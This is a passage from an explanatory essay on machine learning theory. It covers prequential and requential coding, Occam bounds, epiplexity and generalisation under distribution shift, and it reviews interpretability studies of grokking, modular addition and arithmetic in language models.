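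That conclusion depends on storing the parameters one by one. Prequential coding instead sends instructions for producing them. *Prequential* is short for "predictive sequential", and the idea goes back to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. The sender and receiver start with the same training program and random seed, so their untrained networks are identical. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it in exactly the same way. The sender then encodes the second batch with the slightly better network, and so on until all the data is sent. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) writes the procedure out as a pair of algorithms, in which the sender transmits the training code first.

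At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network without having been sent any parameters. The total message length is the length of the training program plus the sum of the running losses, which is the area under the training curve. A network with a trillion parameters can therefore be part of a short description of its data if it learns quickly.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the difference on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The task was to send the correct label for each image to someone who already had the images. Without a model, this takes about 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network's parameters takes more than 8.6 million bits, far more than sending the labels uncompressed. With prequential coding, the labels took 4,100 bits, including those used while the network was learning to recognise the digits.

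The method also detects memorisation. A large network can learn random labels perfectly if it trains on them long enough, and its final training loss will then be very low. But the prequential code encodes each label before the network trains on it, and earlier random labels don't help predict the next one, so the labels are not compressed. Blier and Ollivier prove that no other method could do appreciably better.

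### How much a network has absorbed

The prequential total covers both the data and the network. To isolate the network's share, researchers often subtract the code length of the data under the fully trained network. The remainder is the area between the training curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area as an estimate of the final model's description length.

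Finzi and colleagues apply this estimate to published scaling laws. In the Chinchilla law only the data term, B/D^b, changes during a run, and its average over the run is 1/(1 − b) times its final value. The estimated description length in nats is therefore

D × (B/D^b) × b/(1 − b).

For the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, this comes to about 5.9 billion bits, or 6 per parameter. For the model with ten times the parameters and data, it is about 25 billion bits, or 2.5 per parameter. The larger model has absorbed more in total, but less per parameter and per token. These figures are rough because the Chinchilla law describes the loss at the end of a training run, not during it.

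Subtracting one code from another also doesn't produce a code that anyone could decode. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimate with an actual code. Its starting point is that prequential coding counts the bits needed to encode the exact text, including word choices that nobody could have predicted and that make little difference to what the network learns. In requential coding, a "student" network generates candidate batches of training data from random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A "teacher" network, usually one learning from real data, selects a batch for the student to train on, and the sender transmits only that batch's number. When the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, one of the first candidates will do, so the number is short.

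The description length per token was between a tenth and a hundredth of the prequential length. By this measure, Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, and the trend held over a hundredfold increase in parameters. Larger networks need fewer examples to reach a given loss, so the sender has less to transmit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage comes from the extra computation a larger network uses in decoding. The method also describes the student, which only approximates the teacher, and the description doesn't get shorter when the network forgets something it learned. Even so, the result undermines the common assumption that a model with more parameters must be a more complicated explanation of its data.

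### A table and a rule for the same sums

A short description is valuable because it makes luck a less plausible explanation for a good fit. One example is addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number can be anything from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to write down, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Suppose the rule takes 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of code.

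The table and the rule give the same answers with the same certainty. The code length of the answers is zero with either one, so training loss cannot distinguish them, even though their description lengths differ by a factor of 290.

The Occam bound turns this difference into a guarantee:

test error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

Here *k* is the model's description length in bits, *n* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee requires the training examples to be independent random draws from the same source as the test cases.

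The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. If someone picks a single model before seeing any data, the probability that its training error understates its test error by more than *t* is at most e^(−2nt²). But a learner picks its model after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability, *d*, among all the candidates in advance, giving each model with a *k*-bit description a share of d × 2^(−k). These shares add up to no more than *d*, as long as no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the model's share and solving for *t* gives the square root in the formula.

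Suppose a learner sees 3,831 randomly drawn sums, equal to 30% of the number in the table, and gets them all right. The results for *d* = 0.01 are as follows.

| | Rule | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Description length (k) | 300 bits | 87,000 bits |
| k ln 2 + ln(1/d) | 213 | 60,400 |
| Divided by 2n = 7,662 | 0.028 | 7.9 |
| Bound on test error | 17% | 281% |

With 99% confidence, the rule will get at most about 17% of new sums wrong. The bound for the full table is above 100%, so it rules out no error rate. The table may still be right, but matching 3,831 examples is no evidence that it is, because an astronomical number of other tables match the same examples and disagree about the remaining sums. The table's bound first drops below 100% after about 30,000 draws, by which point the learner would have seen around 90% of all possible sums, whereas the rule's bound is informative after only a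 fraction of them.

The bound is loose even for the rule, whose true error is zero. For models with no training errors, a similar argument gives a limit of (k ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n, or 5.5% here. The code also has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, or the learner could invent one in which "0" stands for the full table and claim a description length of one bit. Chollet's misleading rule, "everything above zero is true", rested on two examples. With so few, the bound guarantees nothing at the same confidence level, even for a rule with a one-bit description.

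The guarantee is better when one abstraction covers several tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, presents Zakerinia and colleagues' version of the bound, in which *k* is the length of a joint description of all the tasks and *n* is the total number of examples. Suppose a learner has 3,831 examples for each of ten different moduli below 128. It needs one 300-bit program that accepts any modulus, plus 7 bits to specify each of the ten. The bound on its average error falls from 17% to about 6%. Describing ten separate tables together would not lower the bound.

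Bounds of this kind were long useless for large networks because the parameters took up so many bits. Qiu and colleagues used their shorter code in a related bound for language models and obtained meaningful guarantees for models with a billion parameters. When they increased parameters and data in proportion, the guarantee became tighter. A larger model can therefore be the safer choice by the standard of Occam's razor on text or images like the training data. These guarantees apply only when the source of the data stays the same, so a learner that has seen only sums modulo 113 has no such guarantee for sums modulo 127.

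### Structure that a limited learner can find

Code length and description length can also be used to study data. Datasets of the same size in bits can differ greatly in how much a model can learn from them. A file of random digits, for example, can't be compressed, but it contains nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues introduced *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset.

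The definition starts from the two-part code but allows only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program that minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

where P(X) is the probability that program P gives to the data X. The length of P* is the epiplexity. The second term, at its value for P*, is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that much time. Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because the best program simply calls every digit equally likely. A string that repeats "01" has almost none either, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Data with high epiplexity are partly predictable, but only by a long program.

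The time limit matters because some data have a short description that takes too long to find. A good pseudorandom generator, for example, produces its output from a short program and a short secret key. A learner with unlimited time could find this description by trying every key, but under realistic limits the output looks random and its epiplexity is close to zero.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps under three rules, all equally short to write down. The first rule produced a regular pattern, which the models learned almost immediately. Under the second, their loss never improved. Under the third, rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was by far the highest.

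Epiplexity also offers an explanation for the chess result. The position-first format had a higher loss but also higher epiplexity, so the networks had more to learn from it, and some of what they learned was useful for judging positions. Finzi and colleagues also estimate that over 99% of the information in a collection of small images is unpredictable detail, and that text contains more learnable structure than either images or chess games. They suggest that this is why training on text transfers so widely. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, and epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, not its relevance to other tasks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar data.

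The Occam bound favours short programs when comparing models of the same data, so the shortest adequate program for any one dataset is still the best. A long program can nevertheless be desirable here because epiplexity compares different datasets, and a dataset that requires a longer program has more in it to learn.

### When the nameable variables cost extra bits

A learner with limited time may have to choose between conceptual compression and a short description of its data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The rule takes a few lines to write, and with enough computation it predicts the grid exactly, however many steps ahead. A person who can't run all those steps can learn to recognise recurring patterns instead, such as blocks that stay still and "gliders" that move diagonally. By learning how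 fast gliders move and what happens when they collide, the person can predict roughly where things will be much later.

Gliders are a clear example of conceptual compression, since the position and direction of one glider stand in for the states of many cells. A program that recognises gliders and applies their collision rules is longer than the original rule, but the extra bits make it faster. Fluid dynamics, Krakauer and colleagues' example, has the same advantage.

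Finzi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with rule 54, though they have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. One kind of network predicted the final row directly, and another first wrote out the rows in between. With little compute, the direct networks did better. Their estimated description length grew with more compute, probably because they were learning more patterns. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the description length dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short rule. A system that can write out intermediate steps may therefore need fewer concepts than one that has to answer at once.

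These bit counts cannot show whether a network contains anything like a glider. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which also measures what networks absorb in training, states that its figures concern predictive compression, not meaning or internal representations.

If compression means a shorter code for the data, scaling and compression are compatible explanations, because more parameters, data and compute lower the loss, and the loss is the code length. Falling loss therefore doesn't favour either explanation. The disagreement is about description length and conceptual compression: whether a network reaches low loss through compact rules or a long list of special cases, and whether its internal variables still work on cases unlike those in training.

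Qiu and colleagues' results remove one argument from that dispute, since a huge number of parameters is no longer evidence of a long description. But the descriptions they found are still long. At roughly one bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters has a description about three million times as long as the rule for addition modulo 113. A description of that length could contain many compact rules or many memorised facts, and we can't tell which from the length alone.

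## What each explanation predicts when the data change

Scores on familiar data cannot show whether a network relies on coverage or on a rule. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, trace this to underspecification, meaning the training data allow more than one solution. To learn which solution a network has found, researchers need to change the data, and the expected result depends on what they change.

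### Three kinds of shift

The mildest shift keeps the same cases but changes their proportions. For example, a network might learn addition modulo 113 mostly from small numbers, then be tested on all pairs of numbers equally often. A harder shift combines familiar parts in new ways, or repeats a familiar step more often than in training, as when a network trained on chains of five sums is tested on chains of twenty. The rule can also change. If the modulus becomes 127, 100 + 20 gives 120, and the old answer of 7 is wrong.

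A system with only coverage would be a store of cases or narrow skills, each of which works where it applies and nowhere beyond. If the data contained the same skills in new proportions, its error on each skill would stay the same and only the average would change. It would handle new combinations that happened to be close to stored ones and guess at the rest. If a rule changed, it would keep giving the old answers until somebody corrected them. For example, a full table of sums modulo 113 has the right answer for 6,441 of the 16,129 sums modulo 127, those where the two numbers add up to less than 113, and the system would have to learn the other 9,688.

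A system with the right compact rule has the same error whatever the proportions, and it handles new combinations apart from slips in execution. Right after the clock changes, it does no better than the table because it still subtracts 113. But it needs only one new number, and a single example, 100 + 50 = 23, is enough to show that the number is 127. Krakauer and colleagues count this ease of revision as part of intelligence, and add that people can often pass on a new concept in a few words. A compact rule doesn't guarantee ease of revision, though, since a short program with 113 worked into every step might be very hard to adapt.

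### A coverage calculation

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, describe scaling much as the quanta hypothesis does, as a frontier that moves from common patterns to rare ones. Suppose the *k*th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and a system is always right on the *n* most common skills and always wrong on the rest. Its error on the training mix is then

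error ≈ (2/√n) / 2.612 ≈ 0.77/√n

where 2.612 is the sum of k^(−1.5) over all skills and 2/√n approximates the part of that sum beyond *n*.

| Skills learned | Error on the training mix | Error on a test drawn evenly from the first million skills |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 90% |

The larger system is nearly perfect on the training mix but still fails nine times out of ten on the even test, because it has learned only a tenth of the million skills. A system that had learned a single rule valid for all of them would have the same error rate on both the training mix and the even test.

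More data closes the gap slowly. In Zou and colleagues' model, the number of skills covered grows as the amount of data to the power 1/1.5, so covering ten times as many skills takes about 32 times as much data. Going from 10,000 skills to the full million takes a thousand times as much.

Failure is more likely when a case needs several skills at once, and Michaud and colleagues found that predicting most tokens seems to depend on several. If a case needs three skills chosen independently, the larger system has all three 99.3% of the time on the training mix and 0.1% of the time on the even test.

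In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) quantify the same problem by proving a guarantee for test data whose proportions differ from those of the training data. The number of examples it requires depends on how badly the training data underrepresent any sizeable part of the test. Here the rarest 100,000 skills make up 10% of the even test but about 0.004% of the training mix, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy on the even test takes at least 2,400 times as many examples as guaranteeing it on the training mix. If some test cases never occur in training, the guarantee may no longer apply.

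A test that weights common and rare topics equally is deliberately harsh. People mostly ask about common topics, so a system that relied on its training data covering the question could satisfy nearly all its users even if it had learned only a small part of what they might ask.

### Short rules that stop holding

The Occam bound's guarantee no longer applies when the test cases come from a new source, and Aaronson and colleagues give an example of how a learned rule can then fail. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits is to identify the animal. Another is to identify the animal and swap the answer if the pixel is yellow. The two rules agree on every training photograph and take nearly the same number of bits to describe, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow.

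A preference for short descriptions would still pick the right rule there, though only narrowly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give cases where the wrong rule is the shorter one, as in Chollet's "everything above zero" example. Suppose the task is to recognise strings with some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training data contain every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing those two can take fewer bits than a procedure for counting and comparing, but the list rejects every longer string that qualifies.

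Yang and colleagues also trained networks on worked calculations. Some could read the whole calculation so far, including text irrelevant to the current step, while others could read only the current subproblem. Both kinds were almost perfectly accurate at the lengths used in training. On calculations 25–50% longer, accuracy fell to 24.5% for the networks that could read everything but stayed at 99.3% for the restricted ones.

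Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. Working with image generators, they argue that the model people would want is typically the simplest one that fits, and they prove guarantees for cases where it is simpler than every alternative. The two views are closer than they seem because the training data determine which rule is shortest. If the strings in the earlier example run to 100 digits, the list needs 50 entries totalling 2,550 digits, while the counting rule stays the same length. Broader data can therefore make a shortcut longer than the real rule, which is one way scale could lead to abstraction.

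Still, more data of the wrong kind can make a learner generalise worse. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* models a learner that picks the rule with the shortest two-part code (the rule plus the data encoded with it), so it picks a longer rule only once that rule saves enough bits across the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner must tell water birds from land birds. A rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs another 0.5 bits per photograph. A rule based on the bird's body takes 1,000 bits and needs another 0.1 per photograph. A third rule, which also uses subtle clues to where the photograph was taken, takes 10,000 bits and needs no more. The learner relies on the background up to 2,250 photographs, on the body up to 90,000, and on the location clues after that. The last rule is the most accurate on the training mix but may fail at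 a new location. Adding photographs from more locations would help prevent this, unlike adding more from the same locations. Networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits switched between features broadly as the model predicts.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem for rules that depend on only a few features. Such a rule transfers if the training and test data match on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, however much everything else differs. This gives a precise meaning to Krakauer and colleagues' idea of screening off irrelevant detail. The learner still needs training data that cover the relevant features, but this takes far less coverage. If the two rules together use three features with ten values each, the data have to cover at most 1,000 combinations, regardless of the values of the thousands of other features. However, nobody can tell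 from the training photographs alone whether the network has also come to depend on the red pixel.

The compression explanation therefore needs a qualification. Compact rules carry over to new conditions if they are correct, but compactness is only modest evidence that a rule is correct.

### Cliffs without missing abstractions

A system that has the right rule but makes occasional mistakes can also show the kind of sharp drop in performance that Vahdati and colleagues attribute to missing abstractions. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right and the system never corrects a mistake, it completes 50 steps without error 61% of the time (0.99^50) and 200 steps 13% of the time.

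*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the task length at which success falls to one half as ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. This length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the system look ten times as capable when measured by task length.

How researchers set the difficulty can make the fall look even steeper. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A player with 99% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle at the following rates.

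| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported collapses of this sort in reasoning models. It rejected the explanation that long answers give random sampling more chances to go wrong, because the models still collapsed with sampling turned off. This doesn't rule out compounding errors, since a network can miscalculate without any randomness. With sampling on, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, so that success rate implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, the model would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, so compounding errors are enough to explain that collapse.

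In the same study, models also collapsed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves and a checkers puzzle that takes 24. To succeed less than 5% of the time over 11 moves, a system has to get about a quarter of its moves wrong, which is too many to be occasional slips. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the river-crossing failures partly to the difficulty of each move, which requires a check of the whole situation. This is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from the length of the task to the single move, where a missing abstraction could well be the cause.

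*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several of the same models, when asked for a program instead of a list of moves, wrote correct code for the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They evidently had the rule in some form. However, the program is a textbook exercise, so they may have recalled it without being able to work it out.

Independent slips are themselves only an approximation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that they fit the data poorly. They suppose instead that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a network selects relevant earlier text, build up over a task until the total crosses a threshold. In one simple version of their formula,

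accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The curve stays almost flat and then drops, so it resembles a cliff even more than the compounding curve does. The general formula fitted most of the eight tasks they tried but failed completely in one case, and they saw some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. A good fit is therefore no proof of a sound procedure, but the shape of a cliff is no proof of a missing one either.

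### How wide coverage passes for a rule

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system has learned a rule when it has only very wide coverage. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage in a way that shows how far it can extend. If two fragments of input have always led to the same result when they appeared in the same context, a learner can swap one for the other in a context where it has seen only one of them. An input counts as covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example.

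One experiment tested this with two random tables. The first table turned a pair of tokens into a hidden intermediate value, and the second combined that value with a third token to give the answer. With 50 possible tokens, there are 125,000 inputs. After training on roughly 20,000 of them, a network correctly answered almost every new input that combined table entries seen in training. On inputs that needed an entry missing from training, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50.

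The amount of data needed grows more slowly than the number of possible inputs. For *n* tokens there are n³ inputs, and Chang and colleagues prove that fewer than about n^2.5 examples suffice, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 tokens, that is about 3% of the billion possible inputs. A network trained on that many examples would score nearly perfectly on the remaining combinations, and a tester might conclude that it had found a general rule. Making the networks about 20 times larger did not change how the data requirement grew.

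The failure outside coverage is weak evidence about the network, since no learner could guess an entry in a random table. Inside coverage, the network grouped together the pairs of tokens that led to the same intermediate value, in effect replacing up to 2,500 pairs with 50 states. Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching, but it is also a modest case of conceptual compression. Unlike a full rule, the grouping covers only pairs for which the training data provide evidence.

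Variety matters more than volume for coverage of this kind. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that extra images of the same combinations did little to help vision networks handle new ones, while a wider range of combinations helped much more. A training set as varied as the public internet may cover nearly all ordinary questions, so testers need to look for unusual ones.

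### Measurements that could separate them

Four measurements give different results for the two kinds of system, at least in their pure forms.

| Measurement | Wide coverage | The right compact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error against training frequency | Rises as cases get rarer | Stays level |
| Error per step against depth | Jumps beyond the depths seen in training | Stays level or climbs gradually |
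| Answers under an altered rule | Old answers persist wherever nobody has supplied new ones | New answers appear throughout |
| Examples needed to learn a new rule | Increase with the number of cases | Stay few, however many cases there are |

The way error varies with frequency is informative only where one rule could apply to all the cases. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) found that models fit common data better than rare data, and that larger models fit more of the rare data. This is unavoidable for isolated facts, such as an obscure poet's birthday, because no rule can produce them. Sums that contain rare numbers would be a better test, provided the model recognises those numbers as reliably as common ones.

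Researchers measuring error per step have to separate each step from the mistakes before it. To remove the need for planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because the models' earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy late in the task was much higher. Earlier mistakes had little effect on models that reasoned before answering. A gradual rise in error is therefore compatible with either explanation, while a sharp rise just past the longest training example is better evidence of limited coverage or of a shortcut that has stopped working.

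Researchers have to choose an altered rule that is unlikely to appear in the training data. If a network was trained on hundreds of different clocks, its training may already cover one with 127 hours. Researchers also need a control problem that keeps the original rule but has equally unusual wording, because unfamiliar wording alone can cause errors.

Of these measurements, the number of examples a system needs is the hardest to fake with a large store of cases. Researchers should also vary the size of the problem, because any system might learn a small new table quickly. Doubling the number of hours on the clock quadruples the number of sums to store but adds only one bit to the description of the rule.

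## Whether trained networks contain compact rules

Researchers can find out more directly whether a network has learned a rule by looking inside it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They work out what the network's internal numbers stand for, then change some of them and check that the output changes as expected. Addition modulo 113 is one of the few tasks for which this approach has produced a nearly complete account of what a network does.

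### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one experiment, a network trained on half of the division table answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on the other half until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get almost all of that half right. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

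The researchers had chosen settings that made the delay extreme, including training that network without weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters a little at each step so that only the useful ones stay large. In other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the networks needed, compared with most other changes to the training. Extra computation could also make up for missing data. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25–30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed raised the median training time by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points makes training five to eight times as long.

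The networks never learned some of the rules. For example, they did not generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the table. That formula takes only a few characters to write, so the existence of a short rule doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### A circuit made of waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer learns when trained on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

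The trained network represents each number as a position on each of five dials, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first dial, increasing a number by one turns the pointer by 14/113 of a circle. The number 100 ends up at 44/113 of a circle after twelve full turns, and 20 ends up at 54/113 after two. Adding the two angles gives 98/113, which is the position of 7, and 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113.

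To do this with ordinary network operations, the first layer turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π/113 times the frequency of the dial. The middle of the network combines these values using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

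A single dial would be unreliable because some wrong answers are right next to the correct one. On the first dial, for example, 15 is at 97/113, right next to the correct answer, 7. The network therefore adds the scores from all five dials. The table gives the total scores of three possible answers to 100 + 20, with every dial counted equally, although the real network weights them slightly differently.

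| Answer | Frequency 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.44 million scores (113 for each of the 12,769 sums). The loss rose considerably when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the waves to the output layer (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 that results from assigning every answer equal probability.

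They could then track how the circuit developed. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit formed and the network gradually came to rely on it, although the loss stayed flat on both training and test sums. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss suddenly dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers had been masking the full accuracy of a circuit that already worked.

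This result supports both explanations of progress. The network gained no data or parameters, only more training, so the extra compute replaced a memorised table with a rule. But the generalisation came from the rule, and grokking did not occur without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a theory in which such a preference arises even without weight decay. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with *n* examples favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

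n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. If a table and a rule fit the examples equally well, the one with the smaller λ wins. As with the rules for telling water birds from land birds, a simple solution can also beat a more accurate one while examples are few. The theory concerns ideal Bayesian learners, though, and ordinary training may not behave like one.

The circuit is compact, but it only works for addition modulo 113. Each of its frequencies is a whole number of 113ths of a circle, so the network would have to relearn all of them to add modulo 127.

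Networks also differ in how they implement the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in transformers but every available frequency in some simpler networks, and that changing the training settings could produce a different circuit. But the use of waves seems fairly general. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures also groks and combines periodic features using the same identities.

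### What small networks can show about large ones

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a compact rule from a fraction of the cases, and that this may not be visible in the loss as it happens. They can't establish how often large models do the same. The small network had one task with an exact rule, and it went through its 3,830 examples 40,000 times. A language model learns thousands of skills together, mostly from text it reads only once, and an approximate method may be good enough for nearly all the sums it encounters.

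Large models could still learn rules without repetition. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the losses on training and test sums fell together, without a long delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. The delay therefore depends on the training setup, and a large model could learn a rule without one. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the network's architecture to make memorising harder, with the aim of skipping the memorisation phase.

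Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests making language models grok on purpose by training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, varied datasets. He thinks this could make them generalise more like people. Nobody has tested the proposal at scale, and Gwern rates it "unlikely" to be right. For now, the only way to learn what large models contain is to examine them, and Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis of a very small network took a lot of manual work.

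### Arithmetic in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. It used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one arithmetic problem into its processing of another to see how the answer changes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the layers that produce the answer were enough to do the arithmetic.

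Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. For 226 − 68, these small increases add up to give 158 the highest score, although no single neuron computes the result. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they regard as neither memorisation nor an algorithm.

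The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems. In another model, Pythia, saved copies from different stages of training showed the heuristics building up gradually from early on. Unlike in grokking, the researchers found no separate mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

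In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models and a newer version of Llama, and reached a conclusion much more favourable to compact rules. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their helices into a helix for the sum, much as the small network adds angles.

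To test whether a language model represents numbers as helices, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal record of a number with a nine-term helix fitted to that record. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the original record and 3.09 for a polynomial with equally many terms. They also traced how one model, GPT-J, adds two numbers. Attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the sum, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers read the answer from it.

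However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix also worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of terms did better. The three models answered between 77% and 98% of two-digit sums correctly, whereas an exact procedure would get them all right.

The two studies may be describing different parts of the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 2 will look like a detector for even numbers, and one that responds to the circle with period 10 will look like a detector for a particular last digit. The helix would then replace a hundred unrelated symbols with nine coordinates, and a collection of partial rules would use those coordinates. On this account, there would be much more conceptual compression in how the model represents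 numbers than in how it calculates.

Both studies also used numbers that each fit in a single token, so their results provide little evidence about long sums, where a model must line up digits and carry. Bie and colleagues found most of the errors in these long sums.

Evidence from commercial models is scarcer because outsiders can't inspect their parameters. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that one pathway estimated the size of a sum while another determined its last digit. Krakauer and colleagues quote their report of "massive complexity" behind the model's answers, even in simple contexts. Newer models, which do far better at mathematics, may use cleaner procedures, but none of these studies tested them.

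### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on lists of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%, although its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

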